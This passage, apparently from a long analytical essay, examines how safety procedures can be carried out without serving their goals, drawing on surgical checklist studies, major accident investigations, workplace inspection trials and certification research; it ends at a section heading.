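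Ramoglou and colleagues recommend that policymakers say openly when they expect a practice to remain symbolic. Their advice is about practices that quantify organisational life, and they exclude those that express an ethical commitment. Extending it to safety records would be risky. If a manager tells technicians that the pump sheets are only for the regulator, they will stop running the pump properly, and the company may lose a useful test. The manager would first have to find out whether the test is useful.

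### Is this still decoupling?

Ramoglou and colleagues note that sociologists described something very similar decades ago as goal displacement, in which people come to treat a means as an end. In *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) examined how the idea relates to older theory. They objected to calling it decoupling when faithful compliance fails, but did not dispute that such failures can happen.

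Haack and Schoeneborn see the two gaps as different kinds of problem. Policy-practice decoupling is a way of staying legitimate, and it gets an organisation into trouble once outsiders start to check. A policy that people carry out without success is, in their view, an ineffective means, and managers need to look at costs, performance and organisational design to improve it. They assign these questions to contingency theory, which explains performance by how well an organisation's internal arrangements fit its surroundings. They think institutional theory should explain why people find a practice meaningful or proper.

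They also doubt that goals are stable enough to serve as a reference point. People often discover what they want by finding out what they can do, so goals are "moving targets" that they adjust to the means available. The aid organisation illustrates this fairly well, although the study of it came after this exchange. Once its staff could count beneficiaries, reaching more of them became their goal. The researchers could call the means decoupled from the end only by judging the organisation against its earlier goals.

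Haack and Schoeneborn also object that Wijen's trade-off is static. Symbolic adoption can be a step toward real change, as it was in the post-communist budget agency. A company that publicly promises more than it does may become "morally entrapped", because critics can hold it to its words. Managers and critics may then revise the goal and the practice together until the two fit. Haack and Schoeneborn argue that a promise that began as decoupling can thus end in effective governance.

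In *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, Wijen (2015) replied that the relation between means and ends had been part of the theory from the beginning, because Meyer and Rowan had described formal structures as myths about the rational means to desirable ends. He added that policy-practice decoupling can also concern effectiveness, since people may be ignoring a rule that its writers believed would work. He rejected the idea that institutional scholars should leave effectiveness to others, and called it "outrageous" to suggest that they study only the failures of symbolic adoption and offer no solutions.

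Wijen concedes that symbolic adoption may well become substantive over time, and that repeated contact can bring people's interpretations closer together. But he does not expect full agreement, because an opaque field allows so many interpretations. Some differences are also conflicts of interest. A firm that wants higher profits has a reason to evade costly pollution controls, however often it meets the people who wrote the standard.

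Much of this dispute is about the borders of a discipline, which a plant manager can ignore. The practical point in Haack and Schoeneborn's objection is that the two gaps need different remedies. More supervision may get a technician to run a pump for thirty minutes, but if the test runs the pump with the outlet valve shut, somebody has to redesign the test. Their claim about moving goals applies less well to major accidents than to corporate responsibility. People argue about how much risk is tolerable and how much to spend on reducing it, but preventing explosions remains the goal even after one happens.

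Wijen's side is more convincing where a useless practice survives because outsiders reward it. If the depot's engineers don't know that a closed valve makes the test uninformative, they have made an ordinary technical mistake and will probably open the valve once someone tells them. But if they have known for years and still run the test that way because the auditor counts signed sheets, a better understanding of pumps will not help. One then has to explain why the auditor, the head office and the insurer all accept the sheets as a sign of a responsible company, which is the kind of question Meyer and Rowan asked.

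### How well supported is the idea?

Jabbouri and colleagues review the research up to 2021. They searched a large database of business research for articles published since 2000 and found 219. After reading titles, abstracts and then full texts, they kept 60 that relied mainly on a theory of decoupling. The review is a little untidy. Its selection table also contains figures from what looks like an earlier search that ended with 42 articles, and its list of 60 includes three works twice, so it covers 57.

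Of these, 31 concern policy-practice decoupling, and 17 of the 31 appeared after 2012. The later articles are some evidence against the view, which Jabbouri and colleagues share, that modern organisations are less likely to adopt policies purely for show. A count of articles is a poor measure of how common something is, but researchers have evidently had no difficulty finding policies that nobody carries out. It seems safer to conclude that monitoring has added means-ends decoupling without replacing the older kind.

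Only 15 works in the list appear under means-ends decoupling. Jabbouri and colleagues describe a study of the British police, where a policy of part-time working only slightly increased the number of part-time posts. They also describe a study of a research consortium whose partners committed substantial resources but still missed the project's goal. They note that decoupling research has dealt mainly with sustainability and social responsibility, and they call for work in other fields. Judging by their titles, none of the 15 works is about preventing accidents. The list includes a study of incident reporting in Chinese shipping, but under policy-practice decoupling.

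Case studies like these show that organisations can carry out a policy in earnest and still fail to achieve its purpose, but not how often this happens. They also do not test Wijen's claim that stricter enforcement makes such failure more likely. To test it, researchers would have to compare similar organisations under strict and loose enforcement and measure results as well as compliance.

*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) makes a related comparison among companies. It begins with Nestlé, which put substantial effort into a system for finding and remedying child labour among its cocoa suppliers but many years later had still not substantially reduced it. The paper then examines why some companies do better than others, using case studies of two mining companies, a water utility and a tobacco company, all large multinationals under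 pseudonyms. The evidence comes from 81 interviews, mostly with managers, and 70 reports, news articles and web pages.

The researchers looked for social and environmental projects that each of the four companies had actually carried out, and asked whether managers and the people the projects were meant to help thought they had achieved their aims. One of the mining companies and the water utility did well, and the other two did badly. Differences in outside pressure probably do not explain the results, because all four companies said that regulation mattered most and pressure from peers mattered least.

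The two successful companies experimented, changing their practices to suit what they found at particular sites. The two unsuccessful ones gathered information across the company and used it to standardise practices. This fits Wijen's argument about uniform rules. Managers also have some choice, since companies that reported similar pressure responded differently. The successful companies had also involved a wider range of their people.

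Four companies are a small sample, and the measure of success depends on opinion. The researchers had to rely on documents for the views of the people affected, including statements that campaign groups made on those people's behalf. A tobacco company may also struggle to persuade anyone that its good works have succeeded, however it organises them. Athanasopoulou and colleagues accept that consistency may help to reduce a company's worst effects, even if doing better than that takes experiment. This matters more for safety than for most of what they study, because a safety rule usually exists to prevent the worst outcome. Among the imaginary depots, the uniform permit helped most at the sites where supervisors had been careless.

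Experimentation is also harder for outsiders to evaluate, which Athanasopoulou and colleagues see as a limit on external monitoring. An auditor can check in a few days whether every depot uses the same permit. If each depot has its own, she has to judge whether each permit suits its site, and at the riverside depot that requires knowing about the storm drain.

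## How can one tell which kind of gap a safety procedure has?

An auditor who visits the riverside depot needs to find out whether staff carry out each safety procedure and whether the procedure serves its goal. Neither answer determines the other, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Goal served | Goal not served |
|---|---|---|
| Staff carry it out | The procedure works | Means-ends decoupling |
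| Staff do not carry it out | Policy-practice decoupling, while something else (or luck) protects people | Policy-practice decoupling, and nobody knows whether the procedure would work |

An auditor has to watch the work, or find a trace it leaves, to learn whether staff carry out a procedure. A diesel pump that runs for thirty minutes every Monday burns a predictable amount of fuel, so the depot's fuel bills are better evidence than its test sheets. A signed sheet shows only that somebody signed it, usually the person whose work is in question, who may sign from habit or fill in a whole month's sheets on the last Friday.

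If fires or injuries happen often enough, she can learn whether a procedure serves its goal by counting them and comparing the depot with similar sites that lack the procedure. If they are too rare, she has to test the connection between the procedure and its goal, for instance by measuring how much water reaches the farthest hydrant.

To diagnose means-ends decoupling, someone must have observed staff following the procedure, and the results must be no better for it. If staff don't follow the procedure, bad results show very little about its merits. It may also be useless, since a procedure can have both kinds of gap at once.

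If a site ignores the procedure and still gets good results, something else must explain them. The careful supervisor's own vapour checks, for example, protected the riverside depot before head office brought in its welding permit. The auditor should look for a safeguard like this before she recommends enforcing the procedure.

### The surgical safety checklist

Surgery is a good test of the classification because operations are numerous and researchers can count deaths and complications as well as completed forms. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a surgical safety checklist in 2008. It has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items include who the patient is, whether the patient received antibiotics in the past hour and whether the sponge and needle count is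 complete. Team members also introduce themselves by name and role, because the checklist is partly meant to get them to talk to one another.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist at eight hospitals, in places as different as Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the complication rate fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

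The researchers also recorded whether staff took six safety steps, such as assessing the patient's airway and giving antibiotics on time. Staff took all six for 34 per cent of patients before the checklist and 57 per cent afterwards, so practice had changed, although omissions were still common. The change in antibiotics is the easiest to connect to results. Three hospitals moved the dose from the wards, where delays were frequent, to the operating room. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 56 to 83 per cent, and earlier research had found that giving them properly could by itself reduce wound infections by at least a third.

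At two hospitals, outcomes improved without a rise in full compliance. At one, in a poorer country, proper use of antibiotics rose from 30 to 96 per cent and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. Yet its staff never completed all six steps for any patient, before or after. An auditor who counted only full compliance would have recorded a total failure. At the other, in a richer country, staff already took all six steps for 94 per cent of patients and continued to do so, but complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. The six steps can hardly explain that improvement. Better communication might, and so might chance or the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to work better when they know they are being studied.

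The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate these explanations, but Haynes and colleagues found that the results held whether or not an observer was in the operating room. There is at least direct evidence that work changed in these eight hospitals and that patients did better, so "the procedure works" is the most reasonable classification.

### Ontario makes it compulsory

Ontario provided a much larger test. From July 2010, its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before the checklist with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. Hospitals across the province reported using the checklist in 92 per cent of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least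 98 per cent from then on. After adjusting for differences between patients, the risk of death went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

If the compliance figures are right, this is means-ends decoupling, because nearly every team used the checklist and patients hardly benefited. But the hospitals reported those figures themselves. Typically a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether a team had completed the checklist, and the ministry then published each hospital's percentage. A hospital that reported 60 per cent would have looked bad beside its neighbours. The figures have much the same weakness as the depot's signed sheets, and without them there is little evidence that Ontario's surgical teams carried out the procedure.

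Urbach and colleagues acknowledge that inadequate adherence may explain their result. Ontario required no formal team training, and hospitals introduced the checklist in different ways. Their paper cites a Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory but teams fully completed it in only 39 per cent of operations. The odds of death there fell by about three quarters among patients whose teams completed it, but not among the others. Selection probably accounts for much of this difference, as Urbach and colleagues caution. For example, a team rushing to save a dying patient may well skip the form.

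The checklist may also have done some good in Ontario that the study could not confirm. The figures are compatible with anything from a fall of a fifth in the odds of death to a very slight rise. They rule out the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues found, but Ontario had less room for improvement. About 60 per cent of its patients had outpatient surgery, and a fifth had eye operations. Even in the earlier study, the death rate at the hospitals in richer countries fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which was not statistically significant either. Urbach and colleagues also suspect that the published literature exaggerates the benefit, because hospitals that improve are more likely to publish.

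### Watching the checklist in use

Researchers who watched surgical teams at work have mostly found less compliance than the paperwork shows. Hospitals in Colorado reported that the checklist was standard practice, but Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, collected 854 direct observations from ten hospitals and found that compliance was incomplete.

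Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared the electronic records of 45 gynaecological operations in a Copenhagen operating room with video and audio recordings of the same operations. The recordings showed that the teams covered 47 per cent of the checklist's items, while the electronic records showed 89 per cent. The teams skipped the final round of checks in nine operations, but it was missing from the records of only three, so at least six records described a round of checks that had not happened.

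The ticks in the records probably reflect how nurses filled in the form more than what the teams did. Nurses ticked the items on a computer screen. In 31 of the records, they had ticked every item in a group that included the risk of heavy bleeding, the need for antibiotics and the display of scans. In the other 14, they had ticked none of these items. On video, every team covered some of the opening items, but no team covered more than 60 per cent of them.

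Møller and colleagues reached the 47 per cent figure by counting an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so an anaesthetist who silently checked the equipment got no credit. Some patients were therefore safer than the score suggests, although the checklist is meant to make people speak. The study also covered only one room, and its staff had agreed to be filmed, which if anything should have improved their behaviour.

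Rennie and colleagues also used video in a study of 212 blood-vessel procedures in Belgium, and found a gap between the pre-procedure checks that were reported and those that were observed. In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on that study, Turley and Brindle (2026) point out that in ordinary audits the person who reports compliance belongs to the team and may be under pressure to report high compliance. They also note that more experienced surgeons were less likely to complete the checklist.

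This evidence makes the reported 98 per cent much less persuasive, though it doesn't show what happened in Ontario in 2010. At least part of Ontario's disappointing result probably came from policy-practice decoupling. Settling the question would have required observers in a sample of Ontario's operating rooms at the time.

Later reviews have not settled it either. Armstrong (2022), in *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes*, found little research on how teams complete the checklist, and such research is needed to explain why it succeeds in some places and fails in others. The reviews lean towards a benefit. *Transforming surgical care and safety* (2025) cites pooled reductions of 44 per cent in complications and 23 per cent in deaths. *Impact of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist relative to its design* also reports better results for patients and better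 teamwork, but with some loss of efficiency and some added workload. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, reports less consistent improvement, as its title indicates.

A large Scottish study is among the more convincing studies. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, deaths among surgical patients in Scotland fell by 36.6 per cent in relative terms, with no such improvement among other hospital patients. A general improvement in hospital care is therefore unlikely to explain the fall. However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider national safety programme, so the checklist may account for only part of it.

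WHO's separate checklist for childbirth is perhaps a better candidate for means-ends decoupling, because researchers observed the care directly. *The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices*, a 2026 meta-analysis, combines more than 6,000 observations with records of over 160,000 mothers and newborns in India, Indonesia and Pakistan. Adherence to recommended practices rose by 24 percentage points, but mortality in the full sample did not detectably change. The diagnosis is still uncertain, because stillbirths were lower by nearly 10 per 1,000 births when observers saw staff using the checklist. Fuller use might have saved more babies, or the places that used it might have given better care anyway.

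### When accidents are too rare to count

The Ontario researchers analysed nearly 1,500 deaths and still could not say with confidence whether the checklist helped. Regulators of oil platforms or chemical plants have far fewer accidents to analyse.

Suppose a country has 200 installations and averages one major accident per thousand installation-years. Over 20 years, or 4,000 installation-years, the expected number of major accidents is four. If the regulator introduces a new safety regime that halves the risk, the expected number falls to two.

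Twenty years later the regulator counts two accidents and would like to announce a success. But the number of accidents varies by chance. If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, they follow what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing two or fewer when one expects four is

$$e^{-4}\left(1 + 4 + \frac{4^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.24$$

The terms in the bracket correspond to zero, one and two accidents. So a regime that did nothing to reduce the risk would produce this apparently good result about 24 per cent of the time. But a regime that had halved the risk would still have four or more accidents about 14 per cent of the time, and would then probably look like a failure.

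Waiting longer helps, but very slowly. Over 90 years the country would have 18 accidents on average if the regime made no difference, and nine if it halved the risk. If the regulator called the regime a success at 11 or fewer accidents, it would wrongly credit a useless regime about 5 per cent of the time and recognise one that halved the risk about 80 per cent of the time. By then the installations, and probably the regulations, would be very different.

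A single operator can learn even less from its own record. In this example, an installation has a 98 per cent chance of going 20 years without a major accident, and one twice as dangerous would still have a 96 per cent chance. Such a small difference is an extreme case of the opacity that Wijen described.

More frequent events can substitute for a rare accident as a measure of safety only if they share its causes. For example, a low rate of cuts and falls is weak evidence that a well will not blow out. In 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. A ceremony on board that day celebrated seven years without an injury that caused lost working time.

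### Checks that bring confidence without knowledge

Where accidents are too rare for their number to measure safety, organisations rely on tests, analyses and audits. In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) call such an activity probatively blind if it gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". The term applies to a particular test or audit on a particular occasion, so the same technique may be informative at one plant and blind at another.

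Rae and Alexander distinguish three roles of safety work. Ensurance makes a system safer directly, for instance by adding a second valve. Assessment finds out how safe the system is, and assurance demonstrates its safety to others, such as a regulator or customer. A single test often serves for both assessment and assurance. People may come to treat it only as a demonstration and forget that it might find something wrong, for instance by scheduling no time to fix anything.

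The simplest cases involve checks that could not have revealed the problem. GS Yuasa, which made lithium-ion batteries for the Boeing 787, scanned every battery for stray debris and wrinkles in the cell windings, and rejected less than one per cent. In January 2013 one aircraft's battery caught fire in Boston and another's failed in flight over Japan. Investigators found that the scanner's resolution was too coarse to show debris or wrinkles of this kind. An Australian government programme paid for home insulation from 2009, and four people died in separate projects. During the programme's first months, auditors inspected less than one per cent of the installations and gave priority to paperwork, because they were looking for fraud such as false invoices. These audits were unlikely to reveal physical hazards such as metal staples near a live cable.

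The batteries also show that several checks can add confidence without adding knowledge. GS Yuasa had documented only one test in which it drove a nail through a cell, and concluded from it that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. Thales, which designed the battery system, used GS Yuasa's figures in its own analysis. Boeing relied on Thales's analysis, and the American aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. The safety assessment put the chance of a battery venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours, but both incidents happened within the first 52,000. A reader who counted four organisations behind this estimate would have overrated the evidence, because much of it came from the same few tests.

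Probative blindness can also occur when a test does reveal the problem. On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew tested the cement at the bottom of the well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. If the cement had sealed the well, the pressure would have stayed low, but it rose. The crew attributed this to a quirk of the equipment and took a reading from a different pipe. The pressure there stayed low, so they accepted the test as a pass, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. Similarly, during the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, a computer model predicted dangerous damage from a piece of foam that had struck the wing. Engineers believed the model overestimated the damage, which they judged acceptable, and little of their remaining doubt reached the managers who decided what to do.

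Rae and Alexander can identify these failures only in hindsight, and they chose their four cases from well-documented accidents and incidents, so the study cannot show how common probative blindness is. They also treat an activity as blind if it was supposed to be informative but left the organisation's beliefs unchanged. This would wrongly include a good test of a sound pump that everyone expected to pass.

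Before an accident, it is more useful to ask what the test would have shown if the fault had been there. Sometimes one can find out by experiment. GS Yuasa could have put a battery with a known defect through its scanner. The depot's engineers could partly block the pipe to the farthest hydrant and run the Monday test, which would not detect the blockage with the outlet valve shut.

### What to look for instead

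Rae and Alexander count it as a separate kind of failure when a check changes what people believe but leads to no effective response. An auditor can therefore look for occasions when a safety procedure led people to change the plant or the work. Design changes, completed maintenance and stopped jobs are probably the easiest to verify, because they leave traces outside the safety file.

Suppose the depot's engineers, while writing its safety case, realise that burning solvent from one tank could flow along a shared drain to the next. The company builds a low wall between the tanks. The auditor can look at the wall, read the builder's invoice and ask the engineers why they chose that spot. If they can explain it, and the drawings from before the safety case show no wall, the safety case has probably made the depot safer. There is less evidence of improvement when a safety case describes the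 plant exactly as it was before the case was written, although a well-designed plant may need few changes.

To check maintenance, she can list the equipment the safety case relies on and pick a few items. If the case depends on a shut-off valve, she can check when a fitter last took it apart and which parts the stores issued, then ask somebody to close it while she watches. She should also ask how long known faults wait for repair. If a depot finds a leaking valve in March but doesn't repair it until November, its inspections work but its response to faults is poor.

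Stopped work is informative because it costs money. The auditor might ask when a supervisor last refused a welding permit, what he had found and what his manager said afterwards. If the company's depots have issued 5,000 permits and nobody has ever refused or suspended one, either conditions have been remarkably good or supervisors do not regard refusal as a real option. The auditor can also compare the permits with the vapour alarms, which record the time automatically. A job that continued through an alarm would show that at least that supervisor did not regard stopping work as a real option.

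These signs also have weaknesses. The company might have built the wall anyway, or built it in the wrong place. Managers who learn that auditors count stopped jobs can arrange a few, much as the aid organisation's staff produced more toilets. Examining a few cases closely is safer than setting a target for their number. The auditor might choose three stopped jobs herself and ask the supervisor, the welder and the maintenance planner separately what happened.

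She also needs an independent reason to think that the change reduces the danger. The surgical hospitals that moved their antibiotics to the operating room meet this standard fairly well. Anyone could see where staff now gave the dose, and earlier research had shown that its timing affects infections. For a wall between two tanks, the equivalent would be a calculation, which an outside engineer could check, of how much solvent could escape and how high it would rise.

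## Does inspection change safety work or mainly its paperwork?

An auditor who interviews three people about one stopped job and has an engineer check the height of a wall can visit few depots in a year. Most inspectors have much less time at each site. They bring a list of rules or questions, talk to managers, look round and write a report, and some can impose a fine. These visits seem to change real work in some settings. The evidence is strongest for everyday injuries in ordinary workplaces and much weaker for the rarer dangers that safety cases deal with.

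### Six Dutch care organisations

In 2011 the Dutch Health and Youth Care Inspectorate began a trial of system-based regulation, which regulators had earlier tried in the chemical industry. Inspectors examined how an organisation made sure that it complied, instead of looking for individual breaches. De Bree and Stoopendaal observed the project until November 2013, and their four stages from goal to outcome come from this study.

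Six organisations volunteered. Two were general hospitals, two provided mental health care, one cared for elderly people and one for people with disabilities. The inspection team spent a day at each, asked managers how they knew that they were in control, and scored the management system on a four-level scale. Each organisation could comment on a draft of the report. The inspectors discussed possible improvements with the managers and imposed no penalties.

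The inspectors found gaps at each stage. Between goals and management system, the main weakness was risk management. All six organisations had signed a national governance code that committed them to controlling their risks, but their managers were more used to talking about results than about the arrangements for achieving them. At the organisation for people with disabilities, an inspector pointed out that the risk analysis did not yet include sexual abuse. A board member answered that staff there reported problems right away. Even if they did, staff can report abuse only once it has happened or somebody suspects it. In most of the organisations, the inspectors also saw plans and activity but no regular check on whether they had worked.

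The gap between management system and practice was clearest at a hospital with about 1,100 protocols. An inspector asked whether nurses knew how to find them and whether the hospital checked this regularly. The quality manager said it did not check regularly, and mentioned that the team included experienced people. The inspector concluded that safe practice depended on individuals, who might have blind spots. The inspectors established that the hospital could not tell whether nurses followed the protocols, though nobody at this visit had caught a nurse ignoring one.

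At one of the mental health providers, the researchers saw staff who knew how to handle an aggressive patient but not where to find the written protocol. These staff had trained for such situations and discussed every incident afterwards. An auditor who tested their knowledge of the files would have marked them down, although in this case their training was probably worth more than the document.

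The main example of a gap between practice and outcome is a mental health provider whose medical director spoke of four or five suicide attempts a day. The inspectors thought well of its treatment, but it had carried out only 15 in-depth investigations despite a large number of reported incidents, and the director could see no clear pattern in the suicides. De Bree and Stoopendaal treat this as means-ends decoupling. The evidence for that is thin, because it does not identify a measure that staff carried out faithfully but that failed to prevent suicides. It shows a different serious problem, which is that the organisation was learning little from its incidents.

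### What had changed a year later

When the researchers returned in the year after the project, they found that all six organisations had worked on their management systems. The organisation for elderly people had set up a safety steering group, and its departments now scored their risks from one to five. One manager had at first given nearly everything the lowest score, but later reported many serious risks. The manager had probably begun to take the exercise seriously, though the location could also have become more dangerous. The steering group also discussed what should happen when an audit finds out-of-date food in a refrigerator. One manager argued that if the next audit finds it again, management has failed to act on the first.

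Scoring risks at all was a step forward by the standards of Dutch healthcare. De Bree and Stoopendaal cite a 2011 KPMG survey which found that only 12 per cent of the hundred largest Dutch healthcare organisations ranked their risks by priority and 4 per cent quantified them.

However, most of what the six organisations had changed was paperwork, such as risk scores, improvement plans and dashboards. These may be useful, and an organisation that has never thought about sexual abuse as a risk probably has to write it down before acting on it. But the evidence that care changed consists mainly of what managers said. A hospital director told the researchers that employees who helped build a new risk system had started to think differently, and that this affected their normal work. The study reports no figures for falls, medication errors or any other harm to patients, before or after the visits.

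Other limits make it hard to tell whether the inspections led even to the new paperwork. The trial had no comparison group, and Dutch healthcare may have been moving towards formal risk management anyway. Managers made some of the remarks that de Bree and Stoopendaal present as signs of recoupling on the inspection days, so they were describing changes that had begun before the inspectors arrived. The organisations were volunteers with a reputation for learning fast. One of the researchers also advised the inspectorate on the method, and both joined the inspection teams. They chose this close involvement to help shape the project, but it meant they were partly assessing their own work.

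De Bree and Stoopendaal say they do not know whether the improvements would last without further visits, and they warn that organisations might merely tick boxes if the law required them to take part. Box-ticking had nearly happened at the organisation for elderly people, where staff at first thought the visit meant they should fill in all kinds of forms. Its quality manager understood the inspectors differently, and persuaded colleagues to think about how they would notice and correct mistakes. In October 2014 she was still looking for ways to make sure of this.

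Inspection need not add paperwork. Van de Bovenkamp, Stoopendaal and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the problem of regulatory pressure in Dutch elderly care*, describe care organisations that reconsidered their rules and created ones that served a purpose. They did this by getting staff and others in the healthcare system to debate where each rule came from and what it was for. A hospital with 1,100 protocols might gain more from such a debate than from a better search engine. But a rule's origin is often hard to trace, and staff may keep a useless rule because they wrongly believe an inspector wants it.

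### Random inspections in California

To find out whether inspections prevent harm, researchers need to compare workplaces that inspectors visited with similar ones that they did not. Levine (2012), an economist at Berkeley, explained in testimony to the US Congress why this is difficult. Inspectors often visit because of an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they visit tend to have more injuries than others. Injury rates also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not anybody inspects, so an inspection that follows a bad year may be credited with a fall that would have happened anyway.

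An inspection can also change the records without changing how many people are hurt. In the late 1980s the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor injury records. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. Inspection had improved the plants' record-keeping, but anyone relying on the injury logs might have concluded that it had made work more dangerous.

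A study in California avoided most of these problems. From 1996 to 2006 the state regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen. All belonged to single-site firms with at least ten employees. The researchers matched each inspected firm with one in the same industry and region, and with a similar number of employees if there was a choice. They counted injuries by workers' compensation claims, because an inspection gives a firm no new reason to record these differently.

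Inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than their partners, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.1 to 17.7 per cent. Among ten firms with two injuries a year each, the central estimate would mean about two fewer injuries a year in total. The cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent, with an interval of 8.3 to 51.3 per cent. The improvement lasted at least five years, which was as long as the researchers could follow it. They found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or went out of business more often.

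The larger fall in costs might mean that inspections prevented serious injuries in particular. The evidence is weak, though, because the two intervals overlap and a few very expensive injuries can greatly change the total.

Levine's estimate of the money saved is also rough. Compensation costs averaged about $25,300 a year per firm, so a 26 per cent reduction saves about $6,600 a year, or $33,000 over five years. For every dollar of compensation, he adds two to five dollars of indirect costs, such as lost production and training replacements, which brings the full saving to between $98,000 and $197,000 per inspection. The two-to-five ratio comes from an insurer's survey of business executives, who may not have measured it.

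Levine described the study as a randomised controlled trial, but a US Department of Labor review disagreed and rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as moderate. Cal/OSHA had chosen the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list from which it chose, so they assembled a comparison group from uninspected firms. Since inspectors had some discretion, this group may have included firms that Cal/OSHA had selected but inspectors had decided not to visit. The study would understate the benefit if inspectors skipped the safest firms and overstate it if they skipped the most dangerous. The reviewers were reassured that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

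This is still the best evidence here that inspection changes more than files. If firms had only tidied their safety manuals, there would be no reason to expect fewer injured workers. Levine adds that if the regulations had been costly and useless, enforcing them would have brought few benefits. So, on average, neither policy-practice nor means-ends decoupling can have been complete at these firms. But because this result is an average, some of the 409 firms may have changed only their paperwork, and some of the rules may have been pointless.

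The researchers did not observe what the firms changed. Levine suggests that a firm might have repaired whatever broke the rules, learned something from the inspector, or just paid more attention to safety after the visit. The study also leaves out inspections that follow accidents or complaints, which make up about half of all inspections nationally. Nor does it cover the effect that fear of inspection may have on firms that are never inspected.

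### Plants that inspect themselves

Regulators have too few inspectors to visit every site often, so it would help if firms did much of the checking. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up a programme in which industrial plants commit to look for and report their own violations. Short and Toffel studied plants regulated under the Clean Air Act and concluded that self-regulation can draw on a firm's own wish to do the right thing but cannot replace enforcement backed by penalties.

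The same two researchers also asked whether plants in the programme polluted less. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reports that plants that committed to self-policing had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators reduced their scrutiny of these plants. The researchers found strong evidence for both effects at plants with a clean record, but no such evidence at plants with a history of problems.

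Regulators therefore seem to have reduced their attention mostly where less was needed. However, the plants had chosen to join, and some may have joined because their managers were already making improvements. A regulator who required every plant to police itself could not expect the same result, because the requirement would bring in the plants with bad records, where the programme showed no benefit.

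The outcome in this study was abnormal releases from chemical plants. Such a release is closer to a major accident than a cut hand is, because releases and major accidents can both begin with a leaking pipe or a runaway reaction. This makes the study more relevant to hazardous industry than the Californian one, although most such releases are far from disasters.

### Certified management systems

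OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, since replaced by ISO 45001. To be certified, a company had to set up certain processes and procedures and satisfy an auditor from a certification body, but it did not have to reach a particular level of safety. Certification therefore provides a fairly direct test of whether a safety system that exists to satisfy an auditor also protects workers.

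Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined confidential records from large certification bodies with government injury data for American workplaces between 1995 and 2016. Workplaces that sought a certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. To separate this difference from the effect of certification, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed over time. They estimate that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 per cent, and cases that led to restricted duties or a change of job by 24 per cent.

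A Danish study of the same year reached a different conclusion. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, used a national register of accidents from 2010 to 2018 to compare 805 workplaces that adopted a certified system with 12,297 that did not. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14 per cent lower two years before certification, and it was 15 per cent lower three years after. The researchers also found no improvement in reportable accidents overall.

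The difference between 14 and 15 per cent is negligible, but each figure has a wide margin of error. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the two figures as independent, puts the real change between a fall of about 18 per cent and a rise of about 18 per cent. A modest benefit could therefore have gone unnoticed. A 20 per cent reduction in severe accidents looks unlikely, but this does not strictly contradict the American estimate, which covers injuries and illnesses of every severity.

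Dyreborg and colleagues suggest that either safer workplaces choose to adopt such systems or workplaces improve while preparing for the certificate. If the second explanation is right, certification may have helped in Denmark after all, because the improvements came before the auditor's approval. However, two years is a long time to prepare, and the study cannot establish which explanation is right.

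Levine's testimony shows how easily selection can make a voluntary programme look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 firms with average injury rates adopt a safety method that has no effect. Two years later, some will have fewer injuries by chance. If the programme admits only firms with below-average rates, as OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs do, only the lucky firms will join. The members will then have a good record and an improving trend, and people will credit the method. OHSAS 18001 had no such entry test, but a company that has just had a bad year may well put off applying. A buyer can reasonably take a certificate as a sign of a safer supplier, but can be much less sure that the certificate made the supplier safer.

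### Audits that correct documents

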